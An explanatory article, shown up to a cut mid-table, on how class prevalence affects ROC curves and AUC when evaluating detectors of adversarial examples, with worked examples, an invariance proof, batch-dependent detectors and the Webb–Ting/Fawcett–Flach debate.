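# Class prevalence and ROC AUC in the evaluation of adversarial-example detectors

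## Detectors, ROC curves and the question of class proportions

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model mispredicts it. The usual illustration is a photograph with faint computed noise added, which looks the same to a person but gets a different label from an image classifier. One defence leaves the model unchanged and adds a detector, a second procedure that tries to identify adversarial inputs. Researchers commonly grade detectors by the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC. They compute it on a test set for which they choose the ratio of adversarial to unaltered inputs. Does that ratio affect the AUC, and is an AUC measured at one ratio still meaningful at another?

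### From score to decision

Definitions of an adversarial example differ slightly. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, require that the altered input be close to the original by some measure of distance, that the model label the original correctly, and that its prediction for the altered input be different. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, a survey of detectors for image classifiers, set an explicit limit on the distance and do not require the model to label the original correctly. A clean input is one that nobody has tampered with.

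Both definitions require the prediction to change, so an attack attempt, meaning any input altered to cause a misprediction, is not an adversarial example if it fails. Failures can be common. Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier*, ran the fast gradient sign method, a quick one-step attack, against an ordinary image classifier, which still labelled 55.7% of the altered images correctly. Under three stronger attacks the figure fell to about 10%. Osakabe and colleagues call all of these images adversarial examples, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, keep an altered image only if the classifier gave it the label the attacker wanted.

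A detector first gives each input a score, with higher scores for inputs more likely to be adversarial. There are many ways to compute this score. Devos and colleagues work with tree ensembles, models that add up the predictions of many decision trees. Every input ends up in one leaf of each tree. Their detector compares an input's leaves with those of each training example that the model classified correctly and that has the same predicted label, counts the leaves that differ, and takes the smallest count as the score. With 50 trees, an input whose nearest match shares 38 leaves would score 12. They hypothesize that a small, carefully chosen change sends an input down a combination of paths that ordinary data almost never take. Vashagh and Razavi-Far instead train a second neural network, the verifier, and define the score as one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the label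 chosen by the first network.

In the second step, the detector compares the score with a threshold. It flags the input if the score reaches the threshold and accepts it otherwise. Depending on the system, the model may abstain from predicting on a flagged input, or the system may discard the input before the model processes it.

Using a detector requires choosing a threshold, which Devos and colleagues concede may be difficult in practice. Vashagh and Razavi-Far set a separate threshold for each predicted label, at the 95th percentile of the scores of held-out clean inputs, so that the detector should flag about 5% of clean inputs. On their three test sets, it flagged between 5.13% and 5.55% of them. Setting the threshold this way requires no adversarial examples and no estimate of how often attacks will occur.

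### Four outcomes and two rates

With the threshold in place, every input falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. "Positive" here means adversarial.

| | Flagged | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Clean input | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Two rates summarise the matrix. The true positive rate, TPR = TP / (TP + FN), also called recall or detection rate, is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags. The false positive rate, FPR = FP / (FP + TN), is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Each rate uses only one row of the matrix.

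Prevalence, written π, is the share of inputs that are adversarial, or (TP + FN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN). A ratio of 10 clean inputs to 1 adversarial example gives a prevalence of 1/11.

Lowering the threshold makes TPR and FPR rise or stay the same, because the detector still flags every input it flagged before. The ROC curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis for every threshold. It begins at (0, 0), where the detector flags nothing, and ends at (1, 1), where it flags everything. The encyclopedia entry *ROC Analysis* (Flach, 2016) gives a way to draw the curve without considering thresholds. The method sorts the inputs from highest score to lowest and goes down the list, taking one step up for each adversarial example and one step to the right for each clean input. A step up has length one over the number of adversarial examples, and a step right has length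 one over the number of clean inputs.

### A curve worked by hand

Suppose a detector gives four adversarial examples the scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and five clean inputs the scores 0.70, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. Walking down the sorted list produces these points:

| Input reached | Its score | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0 | 0 |
| adversarial | 0.95 | 0 | 1/4 |
| adversarial | 0.80 | 0 | 2/4 |
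| clean | 0.70 | 1/5 | 2/4 |
| adversarial | 0.60 | 1/5 | 3/4 |
| clean | 0.50 | 2/5 | 3/4 |
| clean | 0.40 | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| adversarial | 0.35 | 3/5 | 1 |
| clean | 0.20 | 4/5 | 1 |
| clean | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

The area under this staircase consists of five columns, one for each step to the right. Each column is 1/5 wide, and their heights are 2/4, 3/4, 3/4, 1 and 1. The heights add up to 4, so the AUC is 4 × 1/5 = 0.8.

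We can also compute the AUC without the curve, by comparing pairs of inputs. Four adversarial examples and five clean inputs make 20 pairs with one of each. The adversarial examples at 0.95 and 0.80 each outscore all five clean inputs, the one at 0.60 outscores four, and the one at 0.35 outscores two. That makes 16 correctly ordered pairs out of 20, which is again 0.8.

The agreement follows from how the curve is constructed. Each column belongs to one clean input, and its height is the share of adversarial examples that come earlier in the list and so outscore that input. Multiplying each height by the column's width of 1/5 and adding the results therefore gives the number of correctly ordered pairs divided by the total number of pairs. So the AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn adversarial example outscores a randomly drawn clean input.

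When an adversarial example and a clean input have the same score, the pair counts as half. If the adversarial example at 0.60 had scored 0.70 instead, tying with the highest clean input, no threshold could separate the two, and the curve would run diagonally across the first column. The average height of that column would be 5/8, and the total area would be 0.825. Counting pairs gives the same figure, 16.5 out of 20.

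Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this equivalence to radiologists using real data with many ties. One reader had rated 109 CT images, 58 from normal patients and 51 from patients with disease, on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Scoring each of the 58 × 51 = 2,958 pairs as 1, ½ or 0 gave a total of 2,642, or 0.893 of the maximum. The area under the curve, with straight lines joining its points, was also 0.893. They point out that the proof does not assume any particular shape, such as a bell curve, for the two score distributions.

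An AUC of 1 means that every adversarial example scores higher than every clean input, and an AUC of 0 means the reverse. Intermediate values are harder to interpret. A detector that gives every input the same score has an AUC of ½, but, as Flach notes, so does one that gives half of the adversarial examples the highest scores and the other half the lowest. At a suitable threshold, this second detector would catch half of the adversarial examples with no false alarms, which would be useful to many operators. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds, it does not distinguish between the two detectors.

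That averaging also accounts for much of the measure's appeal, because it lets research groups compare detectors without first agreeing on a threshold. *GraphRectify* (2026), also by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, uses AUC as its primary metric for this reason. Other papers report AUC alongside results at a particular threshold. *RTD-Guard* (2026), which describes a detector of adversarial text, gives the AUC and the TPR at an FPR of 10%.

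### Where the class ratio comes in

Every adversarial example is made from a clean input, so a researcher who attacks each image in a clean batch and keeps both versions gets a balanced test set. Osakabe and colleagues did this with 2,000 clean images and 2,000 altered copies, a prevalence of ½. Other proportions are just as easy to defend. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested on 1,000 adversarial examples and 2,000 clean inputs, a prevalence of ⅓. Devos and colleagues used 500 adversarial examples and 2,500 clean inputs on six of their eight datasets, a prevalence of 1/6, and fewer clean inputs on the other two because those datasets were small. One reason to use fewer adversarial examples is the computation they require. Generating them for the experiments by Devos and colleagues took just under 46 hours, while clean test inputs need no extra computation.

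None of these ratios comes from a measured rate of attack, and a prevalence of ½ would be unusual outside a laboratory. In deployment, the attackers set the prevalence, and the operator usually doesn't know it. It might be one input in a thousand or one in ten million, and it might stay at zero for months and then rise sharply within an afternoon.

The ratio matters because some measures of quality depend on it. Accuracy, the share of all inputs classified correctly, equals π × TPR + (1 − π) × (1 − FPR). With a threshold of 0.65, the detector flags two of the four adversarial examples and one of the five clean inputs above, so the TPR is 0.5, the FPR is 0.2 and the accuracy is 6/9, or 67%. If both rates stay the same and the prevalence π falls to one in a thousand, accuracy rises to just under 80%, although the detector is no better. The accuracy of a detector that never flags anything rises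 even more, from 56% to 99.9%. The next question is whether AUC also changes with prevalence.

Some papers claim that AUC is independent of the class ratio. *Benchmark of Data Preprocessing Methods for Imbalanced Classification* (2023) states without qualification that class imbalance does not affect the ROC curve. Devos and colleagues more cautiously call ROC analysis "generally invariant" to class proportions, mention some debate about whether this always holds, and vary the ratio in an extra experiment as a precaution. The argument for invariance is a short proof that holds only under certain conditions.

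The other claim is that AUC misleads when the classes are very unequal. *As easy as APC* (2021), on time series in which one class is rare, warns that ROC curves may then give an "extremely optimistic view" of performance. It recommends curves based on precision, the share of flagged inputs that really are positive. A stronger version of the claim is that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better measure for comparing models on unequal classes. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reject this version in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They used a language model to help review more than 1.5 million papers and found that researchers often repeat the claim without a citation or credit it to papers that do not argue it. They also distinguish two settings that the claim conflates: comparing models with no particular use in mind, and judging a model for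 a deployment where someone can estimate how much harm each kind of error would do.

The two claims concern different things. The first is about whether the AUC changes when the detector stays fixed and the mix of inputs changes. The second is about what the AUC is useful for, in particular whether a high AUC gives an operator any reason to expect useful flags when attacks are rare. The AUC can stay constant as the mix changes and still be the wrong measure to use. Halligan, Altman and Mallett (2015), writing about diagnostic tests in medicine, list among the faults of AUC that it does not account for prevalence, which is nearly the same property that counts as a strength under the first claim.

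*Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), a study of detecting malicious injections into a robot's control, combines both views without contradiction. It uses AUC to compare detector settings, because any fixed threshold would muddle the comparison, but warns that "AUC is not a deployment figure". The monitor makes 15,850 decisions per hour of a procedure. At an FPR of 1%, it would raise about 158 false alarms an hour with no attacker present, and the AUC alone does not show how many attacks it would catch at that FPR.

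The first claim is a matter of mathematics once we specify what stays the same when the class ratio changes. The second also depends on what the operator plans to do with flagged inputs and how many false alarms the people handling them can tolerate.

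## Why changing the class ratio leaves a fixed detector's ROC curve unchanged

TPR depends only on the adversarial examples and FPR only on the clean inputs, so adding clean inputs to a test set changes the ROC curve only if the detector flags a different share of the new ones than of the old ones. This informal argument is correct only under two unstated conditions. Without them, the AUC can be 1 at one class ratio and 0 at another.

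### The proof

Let s(x) be the detector's score for input x, and let t be a threshold. Suppose a share π of all inputs is adversarial, where 0 < π < 1. Let P₁ and P₀ be the class-conditional distributions, meaning the distributions of inputs within the adversarial and clean classes, respectively. P₁ describes how often each kind of adversarial example occurs among adversarial examples, but not how common adversarial examples are among all inputs.

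As shares of all inputs, the four cells of the confusion matrix are:

TP = π × P₁(s(x) ≥ t)

FN = π × P₁(s(x) < t)

FP = (1 − π) × P₀(s(x) ≥ t)

TN = (1 − π) × P₀(s(x) < t)

All four depend on π. To get the TPR, we divide TP by TP + FN. The two probabilities in that sum add up to 1, so the sum is just π, and it cancels against the π in TP. The factor 1 − π cancels from the FPR in the same way, which leaves:

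TPR(t) = P₁(s(x) ≥ t)

FPR(t) = P₀(s(x) ≥ t)

Each rate is a tail probability, the share of one class's scores that lie at or above t, so neither rate depends on π. The ROC curve consists of the points (FPR(t), TPR(t)) for every t, so the curve and the area under it do not depend on π either. The pairwise definition of the AUC gives the same result, because it compares one random draw from P₁ with one from P₀, regardless of class sizes.

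*Resolving power* (Beam, 2023), a comparison of evaluation metrics, gives the example of using height to tell men from women. Men average 178.4 cm with a standard deviation of 7.6 cm, women average 164.7 cm with a standard deviation of 7.1 cm, and both distributions are approximately normal. These figures give an AUC of 0.906, and a threshold of 171 cm picks out about 83% of the men and 19% of the women. None of these calculations depends on the proportion of men in the crowd.

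### The two conditions

The proof treats P₁, P₀ and s as the same at every value of π, which amounts to two conditions.

One condition for the ROC curve to stay unchanged is that the distribution of inputs within each class stays fixed when the prevalence changes. Such a change is called label shift. Adding more clean photographs from the same source is label shift, but doubling the number of attacks while switching to a stronger attack method is not. Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, objected that many real changes in class ratio are not label shift.

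The other condition, separate scoring, is that an input's score does not depend on the other inputs tested. The detector may use any amount of training data and may add random noise to its scores, as long as each input's score, or distribution of scores, is the same in any test set. The detector that Devos and colleagues built for tree ensembles meets this condition because it compares each input only with stored training examples. The verifier network of Vashagh and Razavi-Far also meets it, because its score depends on the input and on two networks that have finished training.

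Together the conditions are sufficient, but not necessary. The ROC curve stays the same as long as the score distribution in each class does, which might happen even if the inputs changed in ways that don't affect the score. This result applies to the population curve; a curve computed from a test set is an estimate that varies with the inputs drawn. At a prevalence of exactly zero, the curve is undefined because the TPR would be 0/0.

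### The nine scores with ten times as many clean inputs

The hand-worked example in the previous section had four adversarial examples, five clean inputs and an AUC of 0.8. Suppose we replace each clean score with ten copies of itself. There are now 50 clean inputs, and the prevalence falls from 4/9 to 4/54, or about 7%.

Each step to the right on the ROC plot is now 1/50 long instead of 1/5, but each clean score now produces ten steps, which together cover the same 1/5. No adversarial example lies between the copies, so the height does not change during those ten steps. The curve therefore has the same corners as before, and the area under it is still 0.8. Of the 200 pairs, 160 are correctly ordered, compared with 16 of 20 previously.

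At a threshold of 0.65, the number of false alarms rises from one to ten, but the number of clean inputs rises from five to 50, so the FPR stays at 0.2. Beam gives a general rule that also explains why the AUC stays the same. If a clean input ranks just above an adversarial example, swapping the two raises the AUC by one divided by the total number of clean-adversarial pairs, wherever in the ranking the swap occurs. A swap therefore adds 1/20 in the original list. In the longer list each swap adds 1/200, but there are ten copies of the clean input to swap, so the total increase is still 1/20.

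### Curve, area, ranking and best threshold

When people call ROC analysis invariant to the class ratio, they may mean that the curve stays the same, that its area does, that two detectors keep their order, or that the best threshold does not move. The proof shows that the curve stays the same, which implies that its area does too. An AUC that stays at 0.8 across several ratios is weaker evidence of invariance than an unchanged curve, because curves of different shapes can have the same area.

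If two detectors each meet both conditions, changing the class ratio also leaves their ranking by AUC unchanged, because neither AUC changes. The same is true of their ranking by TPR at a fixed FPR, such as 1%.

Changing the class ratio can change which of two detectors is more accurate, even though their ROC curves stay the same. For example, suppose detector A scores half of the adversarial examples above every clean input but cannot tell the other half from clean inputs. Detector B scores half of the clean inputs below every adversarial example but cannot tell the other half from adversarial examples. Both have an AUC of 0.75. At a prevalence of 1/10, A can reach 95% accuracy by flagging only the adversarial examples it scores above every clean input, while B can do no better than the 90% it gets by flagging nothing. At a prevalence of 9/10, B can reach 95% and A only 90%. The ranking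 changes because the class ratio determines which point on each curve gives the highest accuracy.

The best threshold moves for the same reason. In the *UAI’07 tutorial on ROC analysis* (Flach, 2007), points of equal accuracy lie on parallel straight lines whose slope is the number of negatives divided by the number of positives. With five clean inputs and four adversarial examples the slope is 5/4. This happens to be the slope of the line between the points that our hand-worked detector reaches at thresholds of 0.80 and 0.60, so the two thresholds tie for the highest accuracy. Copying one class or the other ten times breaks the tie:

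| Threshold | FPR | TPR | Accuracy, 5 clean and 4 adversarial | Accuracy, 50 clean and 4 adversarial | Accuracy, 5 clean and 40 adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 2/4 | 78% | 96% | 56% |
| 0.60 | 1/5 | 3/4 | 78% | 80% | 76% |
| 0.35 | 3/5 | 1 | 67% | 44% | 93% |

The FPR and TPR columns are the same for all three test sets. The most accurate threshold is 0.80 when most inputs are clean and 0.35 when most are adversarial.

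Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias*, describe what happens when prevalence changes but the threshold doesn't. They trained a small network to predict whether a lung nodule was malignant, using 357 malignant and 322 benign cases. With a threshold of 0.5 on the predicted probability, it was right about 75% of the time, with similar error rates for the two classes. In a screening population where one nodule in a hundred is malignant, the same threshold would recall almost one person in four for further examination. They still regard the ROC curve as a useful "prevalence-agnostic summary" of such a model. This is consistent, because the curve covers every threshold and the mistake is keeping the same one when prevalence changes.

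The best threshold depends on the class ratio only under criteria that count errors in proportion to how often they occur, as accuracy does. Under the two conditions, a threshold chosen for a 5% FPR, like Vashagh and Razavi-Far's, still gives a 5% FPR at any prevalence.

### A detector that depends on the test batch

A simple detector shows why it matters that inputs are scored separately. Suppose each input is a single number. Clean inputs are −1 or +1, equally often, and adversarial examples are always 3. The detector computes the mean of the whole test batch and scores each input by its distance from that mean, on the assumption that unusual inputs lie far from the average.

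The clean inputs average 0 and the adversarial examples 3, so the mean of a large batch is 3π. An adversarial example scores 3 − 3π, a clean input at −1 scores 1 + 3π, and a clean input at +1 scores the distance between 1 and 3π. Here are the scores at three prevalences:

| Prevalence π | Batch mean | Score of clean input at −1 | Score of clean input at +1 | Score of adversarial example | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
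| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

When adversarial examples are rare, the mean sits among the clean inputs and the adversarial examples are the outliers. As they become more common they drag the mean towards themselves. Once π passes 1/3 the clean inputs at −1 lie further from the mean than the adversarial examples do, and half of all pairs are in the wrong order. Once π passes 2/3 the clean inputs at +1 lie further away as well, and every pair is in the wrong order. So the AUC is 1 below 1/3, 0.5 between 1/3 and 2/3, and 0 above 2/3. (At exactly 1/3 and 2/3, ties make it 0.75 and 0.25.)

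The change in prevalence is pure label shift, since the inputs remain at −1, +1 and 3 and neither class changes. But the function s changes with π because it contains the batch mean, which depends on π. The proof would hold if we froze the s from one ratio and applied it at the others, but here each ratio produces its own s.

Computing the mean from a fixed reference set of clean inputs solves the problem. The mean is then 0, clean inputs score 1, adversarial examples score 3, and the AUC is 1 at every prevalence.

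### Real methods that use the test batch

Several published methods depend on the test batch to varying degrees. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) tests whether a whole group of inputs could have come from the same distribution as the training data, rather than scoring each input. The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the largest gap between two groups' average values for any function in a chosen family. It resamples the data 10,000 times to estimate how large a gap would arise by chance, and rejects the group if a gap as large as the observed one would occur less than 5% of the time.

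For most attacks and datasets, 50 adversarial examples were enough for the test to reject in all 200 repetitions. The test needed only ten examples for one attack, and 100 for another on a set of handwritten digits. Even with 500 examples, it did not detect an attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per digit. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that the test can reveal an attack but cannot identify which inputs in the group are adversarial. They also note that later work found the approach vulnerable to attacks that use heavier optimisation.

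In a real stream of queries a group will usually contain a mixture, and its composition affects the test. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, measured by how much. Their method compares a batch of queries with a fixed set of clean images in two respects: how widely the batch's features spread, and how much the features of each image shift under small random noise. They ran it on batches of 50 images, replacing adversarial images with clean ones in steps. They did the same for the spread statistic on its own and for an earlier MMD test called SAMMD, which comes from *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (2020). The share of batches that each test rejected was:

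| Adversarial share of the batch | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% | 35% | 4% |
| Spread statistic alone | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 78% | 6% |
| SAMMD | 83% | 62% | 34% | 20% | 5% | 4% |

All three have a target false alarm rate of 5%, so at an adversarial share of 20% SAMMD rejected batches no more often than it would by chance. Every column used the same image classifier and attack.

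Larger batches help USAD detect adversarial images, but the test still misses most batches when few of the images are adversarial. In a separate experiment with a stronger attack and a reference set of 100 clean images, Zhou and colleagues found that when 10% of the images were adversarial, USAD rejected 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. When 5% were adversarial, it rejected 15% and 40%. With one adversarial image in a batch of 50, it rejected 5% of batches, the same rate that the test allows for clean batches.

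In their analysis, halving the adversarial share requires roughly four times the effective sample size to get the same performance. The effective size is nm/(n + m) for n reference images and m queries, so the number of reference images sets a ceiling on it. With 100 reference images, a batch of 50 has an effective size of 33, a batch of 1,000 has an effective size of 91, and no batch can exceed 100. If the adversarial share fell from 10% to 5%, matching the original performance of a batch of 50 would take an effective size of about 133, so the defender would need more reference images as well as more queries.

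These are rejection rates for whole batches, so relating them to an AUC for single inputs takes some care. If each batch is classified as a unit, changing the adversarial share within a batch changes what the positives look like, which is not label shift. The class ratio is then set by the share of batches that contain any attack. The invariance proof applies to that ratio, provided that attacked batches keep the same composition and the test handles each batch separately. A surge of attacks would probably raise both shares at once. If the operator instead assigns the batch's result to every image in it, all the images in a batch tie, so the AUC within a batch is ½ for any mix of adversarial and clean images.

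Other methods, called transductive, do score single inputs but use the test data to help. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (2024) concerns inputs from outside the training distribution, which need not be adversarial. One variant of its detector uses extra information from a "contaminated" set, made by merging all the normal and outlying samples and picking 100 at random. The number of outliers in that set depends on the ratio in the merged pool. A balanced pool would supply about 50, while a pool with 1% outliers would supply one on average and none in more than a third of draws.

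Batch normalisation, a common component of neural networks, can also make an input's score depend on the rest of the test set, though less obviously. It subtracts a mean from each internal feature and divides by a standard deviation. *Zero-Shot Anomaly Detection via Batch Normalization* (2023) uses it as the basis of an anomaly detector. The dependence arises if the network recomputes the mean and standard deviation on each test batch, much as in the example with −1, +1 and 3, but not if it uses values fixed during training.

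The direction of the error is hard to predict. A balanced test set gives the batch-mean detector an AUC of 0.5, which would lead a researcher to discard a method that works perfectly when attacks are rare. A batch full of adversarial images makes detection with the group tests look much easier than it would be in a stream where attacks are rare. Testing at several ratios is therefore useful for detectors like these, but it is unnecessary under label shift for a detector that scores inputs separately, because the proof shows that its ROC curve stays the same.

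### The class ratio in the training data

Changing the class ratio in the training data, unlike changing it in the test data, can produce a different detector. For their second system, which identifies individual adversarial inputs, Grosse and colleagues added an output class to the classifier and trained it on batches of two-thirds legitimate and one-third adversarial examples. Once trained, the network processes each input separately, and under label shift its ROC curve does not depend on the test ratio. Retraining it with one-tenth adversarial examples would produce another network with its own ROC curve, and the proof does not cover comparisons between the two.

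In an ideal case the curves would coincide anyway. Let ρ be the adversarial share of the training data, and let p₁(x) and p₀(x) be how likely input x is within each class. By Bayes' rule, the odds that x is adversarial are

ρ/(1 − ρ) × p₁(x)/p₀(x).

Changing ρ multiplies every input's odds of being adversarial by the same constant. A learner that recovered these odds exactly would rank inputs in the same order at any training ratio, and only the threshold would need to change. Moving from a balanced training set to one with ρ = 1/10 divides all the odds by nine, so an input that used to get a probability of 0.5 would now get 0.1.

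Real learners have limited data and imperfect models, so the class ratio in training can affect which patterns they find. Le Folgoc and colleagues warn that a model trained under a false assumption about prevalence is likely to learn wrong associations between inputs and outcomes, and they think trying to correct this afterwards by moving the threshold is misguided.

Maloof (2003), in *Learning When Data Sets are Imbalanced*, tested how much this matters on a problem with no adversary, finding rooftops in aerial images. The data contained 781 rooftops and 17,048 other shapes. He set aside 40% for testing and made ten training sets from the rest by keeping all the rooftops and discarding more and more of the other shapes. He made ten more by copying the rooftops ten times, twenty times and so on. Each training set gave one classifier and so one point on the ROC plot. Maloof averaged the points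 over ten repetitions and compared them with the curve he got by training once and moving the threshold.

The three curves were almost identical for naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic learner, and similar but further apart for C5.0, which learns decision trees. Maloof concluded that resampling the training data produces nearly the same classifiers as moving the threshold.

Naive Bayes estimates how the features are distributed within each class and then multiplies by the class proportions. Copying every rooftop ten times leaves the estimates within each class essentially unchanged and alters only the constant in the formula above, which helps explain the agreement for naive Bayes. C5.0 chooses where to split the data partly by class proportions, so resampling can change the tree itself. Neural network detectors are closer to C5.0, since the training ratio influences every update to their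 weights.

Maloof acknowledges testing only one dataset and two learners, though he cites earlier theory that points the same way. Resampling also has practical limits, because discarding examples may leave too few to learn from, and making rooftops 90% of the training data would take about 196 copies of each. The copying experiment covered only a short stretch of the curve, with FPRs from 0.16 to 0.29 for naive Bayes. Each training set contributed a single point, so the experiment shows that those points lie near a common curve, but not that each resampled classifier would have had the same AUC if run at all its own thresholds.

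## The dispute between Webb and Ting and Fawcett and Flach

The invariance proof assumes that the inputs within each class keep the same distribution when prevalence changes. In a 2005 article in *Machine Learning*, Webb and Ting described two situations in which this assumption fails, and advised caution in using ROC analysis to predict how a classifier will perform at a new class ratio. Fawcett and Flach (2005) replied in the same journal, in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, that the objection applies mainly to one kind of problem and that the assumption holds in some realistic problems of another kind.

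Fawcett had helped to popularise the claim that Webb and Ting disputed, that a ROC curve stays the same at every class ratio. In their reply, Fawcett and Flach trace the claim to *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, which Fawcett wrote with Foster Provost. Provost and Fawcett wanted classifiers that people could use without knowing precisely how serious each kind of error is or how common each class is. A ROC curve suits that purpose well if it does not change with the class ratio.

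### Webb and Ting's objection

The objection is that using today's TPR and FPR to forecast performance at another prevalence assumes that both rates will stay the same. Barring coincidences, they do so only if the members of each class keep looking the way they did. Whatever makes a class more or less common may also change what the members of that class, or of the other one, look like. If it does, TPR, FPR or both will change along with prevalence, and the old ROC curve will no longer describe the classifier.

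Webb and Ting think it unreasonable to expect accurate predictions from ROC analysis in two cases. In the first, the class depends causally on some of the input's attributes. In the second, a class contains causally relevant subclasses whose frequencies can vary at different rates.

Their example of causal dependence, taken from a 1987 paper by Quinlan, is a small problem of predicting whether a golf enthusiast will play. The two attributes are the playing conditions, which are pleasant or unpleasant, and the golfer's prior commitments, which leave him busy or free. He plays if and only if he is free and the conditions are pleasant. The attributes cause the class, since good weather leads to golf and golf has no effect on the weather.

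The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the exchange. Suppose a classifier uses only the weather and predicts golf on every pleasant day. The golfer plays only when the weather is pleasant and he has no other commitments. If these two conditions are independent and each holds half of the time, he plays on 25 days out of 100. The classifier predicts golf on all 25, so its TPR is 1. It also predicts golf on 25 of the other 75 days, when the weather is pleasant but he is busy, so its FPR is 25/75, or 0.333.

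The classifier has only two possible scores. A day with golf scores higher than every unpleasant day without golf and ties with every pleasant day without golf. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is 1 − FPR/2, or 0.833.

Now let golf become more common, first because the weather improves and then because the golfer has more free time:

| | Chance of pleasant weather | Chance of being free | Prevalence of golf | TPR | FPR | AUC |
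|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original conditions | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.333 | 0.833 |
| Better weather | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| More free time | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.917 |

Prevalence rises from 0.25 to 0.40 in both cases, but the AUC falls when the weather improves and rises when the golfer has more free time. With better weather, most days without golf are pleasant days when the golfer is busy, and the classifier gets all of those wrong. With more free time, most days without golf have bad weather, and the classifier gets those right. We therefore cannot tell whether the AUC will rise or fall unless we know why prevalence rose.

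A researcher can also raise the prevalence to 0.40 by randomly discarding days without golf, with no change in the weather or the golfer's diary. Of 200 days under the original conditions, 50 have golf and 150 do not. Discarding half of the 150 leaves 75, so 50 of the remaining 125 days have golf. About a third of the 75 are pleasant, as before, so the AUC is still 0.833. Random discarding changes only the number of days without golf, whereas a change in the weather or the diary also changes the proportion of those days that are pleasant.

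Changes in weather and free time can also cancel each other's effect on the FPR. If the chance of being free rises to 0.8 and the chance of pleasant weather rises to exactly 5/7, prevalence becomes 4/7 and the FPR remains one third. The example gives no reason for the two chances to change together in this way, which helps explain why, according to Fawcett and Flach, Webb and Ting held that ROC analysis remains valid after a change in class distribution only in very rare circumstances.

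A classifier that used the golfer's commitments as well as the weather would have a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0 under all of these conditions. The AUC changes only because the weather-only classifier makes mistakes, and because the days on which it makes them become more or less common among the days without golf.

### Fawcett and Flach's reply

Fawcett and Flach agree with this analysis of the golf problem. They call it an X → Y domain, because the observed attributes X influence the class Y, and they accept that a change in the base rate of Y in such a domain will probably change TPR and FPR. But they read Webb and Ting as using the golf example to cast doubt on ROC analysis in general, which they think goes too far.

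Fawcett and Flach point out that causation can also run the other way, in Y → X domains, where the class determines how probable each observed attribute is. We can picture a classifier that receives a mixture of two populations, one for each class. Prevalence changes when one population's share of the mixture grows, while each population itself stays the same. Webb and Ting had called this "stratified sampling". Fawcett and Flach object that the phrase suggests a researcher deliberately choosing the proportions, when the same change can happen naturally as whatever produces one class becomes more or less active.

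Fawcett and Flach's leading example is infectious disease. An organism causes fever, coughing and weakness, and the task is to tell from these symptoms who is infected. During an epidemic more people are infected, so the symptoms become more common in the population. But as long as the organism does not mutate, infected people have the same symptoms in the same proportions. A symptom checker that caught 80% of infections before the epidemic should catch 80% during it.

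Fawcett and Flach's other example is a factory that coats fluorescent tubes with a heated vapour. When a heating element runs too cool, the coating comes out uneven, and the tube gives abnormal readings in the tests at the end of the line. Elements fail more often as they age, so the share of defective tubes rises, but an individual defective tube looks the same as before. They acknowledge that this could change, since organisms mutate and equipment can break down in new ways, but they claim that prevalence can easily change without such developments.

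In the infection example, the TPR and FPR could change during an epidemic even if the organism still causes the symptoms and has not mutated. A second infection might spread at the same time and give uninfected people fever and coughs, which could raise the FPR. Worried people might also start coming for tests with milder symptoms, which could lower the TPR. The example therefore depends mainly on Fawcett and Flach's condition that the two populations stay the same, and the causal direction only makes that condition more plausible.

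### The concession about subclasses

Fawcett and Flach make a related point with an example from mobile-phone fraud, where the task is to decide from an account's calls whether a fraudster is using it. They treat this as a Y → X domain, with legitimate users' calls as one population and fraudsters' calls as the other. Promotions, competing companies and security weaknesses in the network can change the size of either population.

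But each population has subgroups. The legitimate users may include business people, teenagers and people who keep a phone for emergencies, and there may be different kinds of fraudster too. If fraud increases because one kind becomes more active, the typical fraudulent account changes even though no individual fraudster behaves differently. This is the second of Webb and Ting's two cases. Fawcett and Flach concede that TPR and FPR may then change and that this is a problem for ROC curves "even though the domain is Y → X".

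The size of the effect follows from the pairwise definition of the AUC. Suppose there are two kinds of fraudster, A and B, and a detector has an AUC of 0.95 on A and 0.70 on B, each measured against the same legitimate accounts. If A makes up a share w of all fraudsters, a randomly drawn fraudster belongs to A with probability w, so

AUC = w × 0.95 + (1 − w) × 0.70.

With 100 fraudsters of each kind, w is one half and the AUC is 0.825. Let the number of fraudsters now double to 400 in three different ways (the figures are again only an illustration):

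| Source of the increase | Fraudsters of kind A | Fraudsters of kind B | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds double | 200 | 200 | 0.825 |
| Only A grows | 300 | 100 | 0.888 |
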